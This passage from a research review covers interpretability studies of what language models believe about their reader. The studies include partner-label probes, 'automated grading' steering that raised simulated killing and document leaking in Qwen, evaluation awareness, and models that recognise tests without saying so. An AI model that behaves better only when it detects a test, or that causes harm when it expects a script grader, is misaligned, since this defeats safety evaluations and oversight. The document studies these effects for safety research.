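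The partner's label changed 17 of 23 measures of the conversation, and the code word changed none. Llama asked more questions, mentioned mental states more often and used more filler such as "like" with supposed humans, and was more polite and more positive with supposed AIs. Total hedging stayed the same. Metzgar ran a parallel study on 23 people, who also talked to an AI that was labelled as a human in some conversations and as an AI in others. The label changed far fewer measures for them, and in social conversations they asked more questions when they thought the partner was an AI, so Llama wasn't simply copying how these people treat machines.

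Metzgar then trained a probe at each of 41 layers to predict the partner's label from Llama's state just before it replied. The best probe was right 79.5% of the time. The best probe for the code word reached 55.0%, about what the best of 41 probes would score by chance on 400 test conversations. The label probes must therefore be using something other than the words "a human".

The probe could still be detecting the style of the conversation. By the time Metzgar recorded the activations, Llama had asked supposed humans more questions and used more filler with them. The code-word conversations had no such difference in style, so this control can't rule out that explanation. Recording the activations before Llama's first reply would avoid the problem.

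Steering reproduced much of the label's effect. Metzgar pushed Llama along the probes' directions at 15 layers while it answered 60 questions, and 13 of 21 measures changed. The label had changed 15 of the same 21. Eleven measures appear on both lists, and all 11 moved the same way, which is a good match by the standards of this field. (The choice of steering strength depended partly on how many measures changed, which favours the result.)

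However, one sample reply suggests that the push changes Llama's own persona rather than its belief about its partner. Asked how to get a neighbour to be quieter, Llama normally gives a numbered list of tips. It gave much the same list when pushed towards "AI", but when pushed towards "human" it filled its advice with "\*giggle\*" and "\*blush\*". A chatbot normally talks to people, so believing that its partner is human ought to change its reply little, and believing that its partner is an AI ought to change it more. The reply reads more like Llama impersonating a nervous person than addressing one, though this is only one example.

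Metzgar also compared the partner direction with directions from paired descriptions of human and AI minds, such as a person taking a deep breath to calm down and an AI running a cooldown routine. All ten mental topics aligned with the partner direction more closely than a biological comparison did (a human's cells repairing a wound and an AI's subroutines repairing a module). Since the biological comparison also contrasts a human with an AI, the words "human" and "AI" alone don't explain the closer alignment. Metzgar leaves open whether Llama uses something like a theory of mind or has only learned that text about humans contains more questions. Metzgar plans to test removing the mental information, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

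### Marked by a person or by a script

In September 2026, the forum post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reported a more worrying effect of beliefs about the reader. The researchers gave 270 pairs of prompts to Qwen3.6-27B. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but in one they told the model that a script would verify its answer, and in the other that a human would evaluate it. They averaged the difference in activations at the last token before the reply, then added multiples of that average at layer 36 while the model worked on other tasks.

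Pushing Qwen towards the script made it more likely to cause an executive's death in one simulated office scenario and to leak confidential documents in another. Pushing it towards the human made both less likely. Results in other tests were mixed. The script direction slightly improved behaviour in a blackmail scenario, and in text adventures it led to more killing but less deception. The researchers guess that deception fell because nobody can deceive a script. But the deception in these games is aimed at other characters, not the grader, so this explanation doesn't quite fit a belief about the reader.

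Such a vector could work by pushing towards the script or away from the human. A reader asked whether the effect came from the word "human" in general or depended on the wording about evaluation, and the researchers replied in a comment with two more directions. Each comes from comparing a task with no note about grading to the same task with one of the notes. The two directions had similar lengths and a cosine of about 0.8, so telling Qwen about a human grader changes its state in largely the same way as telling it about a script.

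When the researchers steered with the human-grader direction, pushing towards the human again reduced misaligned acts in the office scenarios. Pushing away from the human didn't increase them, although it had with the original vector. The researchers conclude that the harm comes mostly from the model's belief that a script will grade it, not from losing its representation of a human.

A small example shows why the two pushes differ. Suppose that the state without a note is (0, 0), that the human note moves it to (3, 1), and that the script note moves it to (3, −1). The cosine is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. The first number is what the notes share, perhaps "someone is grading", or only "the prompt contains a note". The second number is who is grading. The three ways of steering are then:

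| Push | Change in what the notes share | Change in who is grading |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the script, with the original vector | 0 | 2 towards the script |
| Towards the human, with the new direction | +3 | 1 towards the human |
| Away from the human, with the new direction | −3 | 1 towards the script |

Subtracting "a human is grading" therefore mostly subtracts the idea of being graded, and doesn't add "a script is grading". If the office scenarios mention no grader, the state starts near zero on the first number and the push takes it to −3, a value an ordinary prompt would probably never produce. The researchers also used a tool that lists the words a direction promotes. It listed words such as "critic" for the human end, but common Chinese tokens with no clear theme for the opposite end.

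The example doesn't fully explain the results. If misconduct depended linearly on these two numbers, pushing away from the human would have raised it by as much as pushing towards the human lowered it. Misconduct could have risen, since the original vector raised it. The response must therefore be nonlinear, and the null result doesn't prove that a belief in a script causes the harm. A more direct test would add the script-note direction, which is (3, −1) in the example. The researchers computed that direction but don't report steering with it.

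### Who is judging and what they reward

The original vector mixes two other things. A script that checks an answer against a key rewards correctness, while a person who evaluates an answer rewards its general quality. Another reader of the post separated the two with 48 tasks and four notes, in which a machine (M) or a human (H) judges either correctness (C) or quality (Q). This gives one direction for the judge and one for the criterion:

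$$v_{\text{judge}} = \tfrac12[(MC - HC) + (MQ - HQ)], \qquad v_{\text{criterion}} = \tfrac12[(MC - MQ) + (HC - HQ)].$$

Their sum is $MC - HQ$, which is essentially the vector in the post. The original vector had a cosine of 0.66 with the judge direction and 0.76 with the criterion direction. It also had a cosine of 0.54 with a direction that distinguishes a program from a person *archiving* the answer without judging it, so part of the vector is unrelated to grading.

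The overlap between the two directions was removed, and the model was steered with what remained of each. Each cell in the table shows how the result changes as the steering strength goes from −0.1 to +0.1. The last column shows how much higher answers scored under the stated grading instructions than would be expected from their general quality.

| Direction | Caused the death | Leaked documents | Score above quality |
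|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 54% → 88% | 72% → 88% | 13 → 23 |
| Machine rather than human | 72% → 72% | 72% → 72% | 12 → 23 |
| Correctness rather than quality | 56% → 78% | 50% → 92% | 18 → 15 |
| Random | 66% → 72% | 78% → 62% | 18 → 17 |

Harmful acts varied with the grading criterion, while the model's attempts to game the score varied with the judge. If this holds up, the violence has little to do with whether the model expects a human or a machine reader and depends more on whether it expects credit only for a correct result.

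The evidence is weak. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 runs per cell. With that many runs, a gap of up to about 18 points could easily be chance. At three times the strength, a random vector moved the leaking rate from 94% to 48%, so we can learn little about these scenarios from the stronger pushes. The reader also describes the work as rushed.

It is also unclear whether Qwen has a belief about a grader in any rich sense. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* builds on *RL creates split personas*, a forum post from August 2026, which says that rewarding a model for success teaches it to adopt whichever persona earns the reward in a given context. The researchers' best guess is that Qwen has such habits without reasoning about who will grade it. But an internal state that signals a grader and triggers such a habit would still count as a belief in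 the thin sense used in this literature, because it carries information and affects behaviour. It is not yet known how much information that state contains, and in particular whether it includes what the grader wants.

### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If models behave better when they recognise a test, safety tests will make them look safer than they are.

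Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal representation of being evaluated in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a direction in the activations from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then used it to distinguish 100 questions in MASK, an honesty test, from 100 messages that real people had sent to chatbots. At the best layer, the AUC was above 0.7 in every model, and a comparison with random directions suggests that this separation wasn't a general property of the activations. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUC fell below 0.5, which means that the direction tended to rank the real messages as more test-like than the MASK questions.

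The internal reading barely correlated with how clearly the models' replies showed awareness of a test. GPT-5.4 rated this awareness from 0 to 3 in replies to 1,000 MASK questions, and at least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. The correlation between the reading and the rating was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six models a random direction correlated more strongly with the rating. However, so few replies scored above 0 that there was little variation for any reading to predict.

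Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models. Steering towards "AI evaluator" raised the average rating by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and many replies were empty. Steering the opposite way couldn't lower ratings that were already close to zero. Some of the steering vectors were as long as a typical activation, twice the relative strength at which the "blissful" direction made Claude lose track of a request about fraud. The rating is also a measure of talk about tests, which a direction built from the word "evaluator" could produce directly.

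The direction also mixes who is reading with whether they are judging, much as the grader vectors do, because a "real user" differs from an "AI evaluator" in both ways.

Other experiments measured what models did rather than what they said. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering Qwen3 to be less aware of being tested doubled the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks, though the effects varied between models. The forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) that describes steering a Claude model against test awareness. The steered model misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did without steering, and steering in random directions had much smaller effects.

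System cards also show that models can recognise tests more often while mentioning them less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the UK AI Security Institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 detected 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have recognised some tests only when asked, so these figures don't show what it believed during them. *Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts Anthropic's finding that learned features related to evaluations became active more often in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during its later training.

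### Tests and prompts that look like tests

Benchmark questions tend to have lettered options and a neutral tone, and a probe for evaluation awareness might detect only those features. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, to separate benchmark questions from user messages. When another model rewrote ordinary user messages as benchmark questions, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone.

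Devbunova then trained a second probe on both kinds of content in both formats. It labelled only 7.2% of the rewritten user messages as tests, and 100% of the conversational test items. These results don't establish that the probe detects context rather than format. The conversational items are opening lines from a collection of dialogues, and nothing in them tells a reader that they come from a test, so the probe has probably learned to recognise the collection. A language model wrote the rewritten messages, and the probe may have recognised its style.

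Heidari and colleagues avoided part of this problem by computing their direction from prompts with matched style and content. The title of *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) suggests that larger models may depend less on format. In simulated office scenarios, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than on how realistic the scenario looked.

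Donnelly and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that format and context both contribute. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to a standard multiple-choice benchmark but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. When they added a sentence saying that the interaction was an evaluation, the rate rose to 94.3% on the same HarmBench requests and from 14.8% to 62.1% on real user messages. The requests hadn't changed, so their style can't explain the rise. However, the sign is an imperfect record of what the model recognises, because in simulated office scenarios the added sentence raised the rate only from 0.2% to 0.4%.

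None of the methods they tried could reliably predict the sign from the activations before it appeared. These included ten linear probes and several *activation oracles*, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about activations. The probes and oracles came from the model before its special training, which may have moved the relevant directions. Still, their failure is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's estimate of unspoken awareness in a blackmail evaluation, which was made with an activation oracle, according to another system-card passage in Ivanov's thread.

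### What the reader expects

A model might become careful whenever a prompt looks like a test, or it might estimate what the particular reader will reward. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need readers who would judge the same answer differently.

In an experiment of this kind, OpenAI researchers trained a model on invented documents in which graders reward one way of writing Python code, while the user or OpenAI's leadership prefers another, or a fictional EU regulation calls for it. The model can't write the code both ways, so its choice shows whether it follows the graders' preference. A general habit of writing neat code for tests would not favour the graders' way over the other.

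The canal question allows a similar comparison with prompts alone. A researcher would add one of six notes to it:

| | Doesn't judge | Penalises hedging | Penalises overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | "A person will file your answer." | "A person will deduct marks for hedging." | "A person will deduct marks for overconfidence." |
| Script | "A script will file your answer." | "A script will deduct marks for hedging." | "A script will deduct marks for overconfidence." |

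Each version would come in two formats, as a casual message and as "Question 7 (2 marks)". A state that represents who is reading should differ between the rows, even in the first column. A state that represents being judged should differ between the first column and the other two. A state that represents what the reader expects should differ between the last two columns, where the reader and the format are the same. A state that only registers the style of a test should change with the format but not with the notes.

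These notes also act as instructions, so the model might hedge less only because the prompt mentions a penalty for hedging. To check this, a researcher could say that the penalty applies to someone else's answer. The researcher could also describe the reader without saying what they want from this answer, such as an editor who cuts every "probably" or a lawyer who dislikes unsupported claims. The next step would be to copy the model's internal state from the lawyer's prompt into the editor's, only at the tokens that describe the reader. If the model then began to hedge about the date, it would be using an estimate of what its reader wants.
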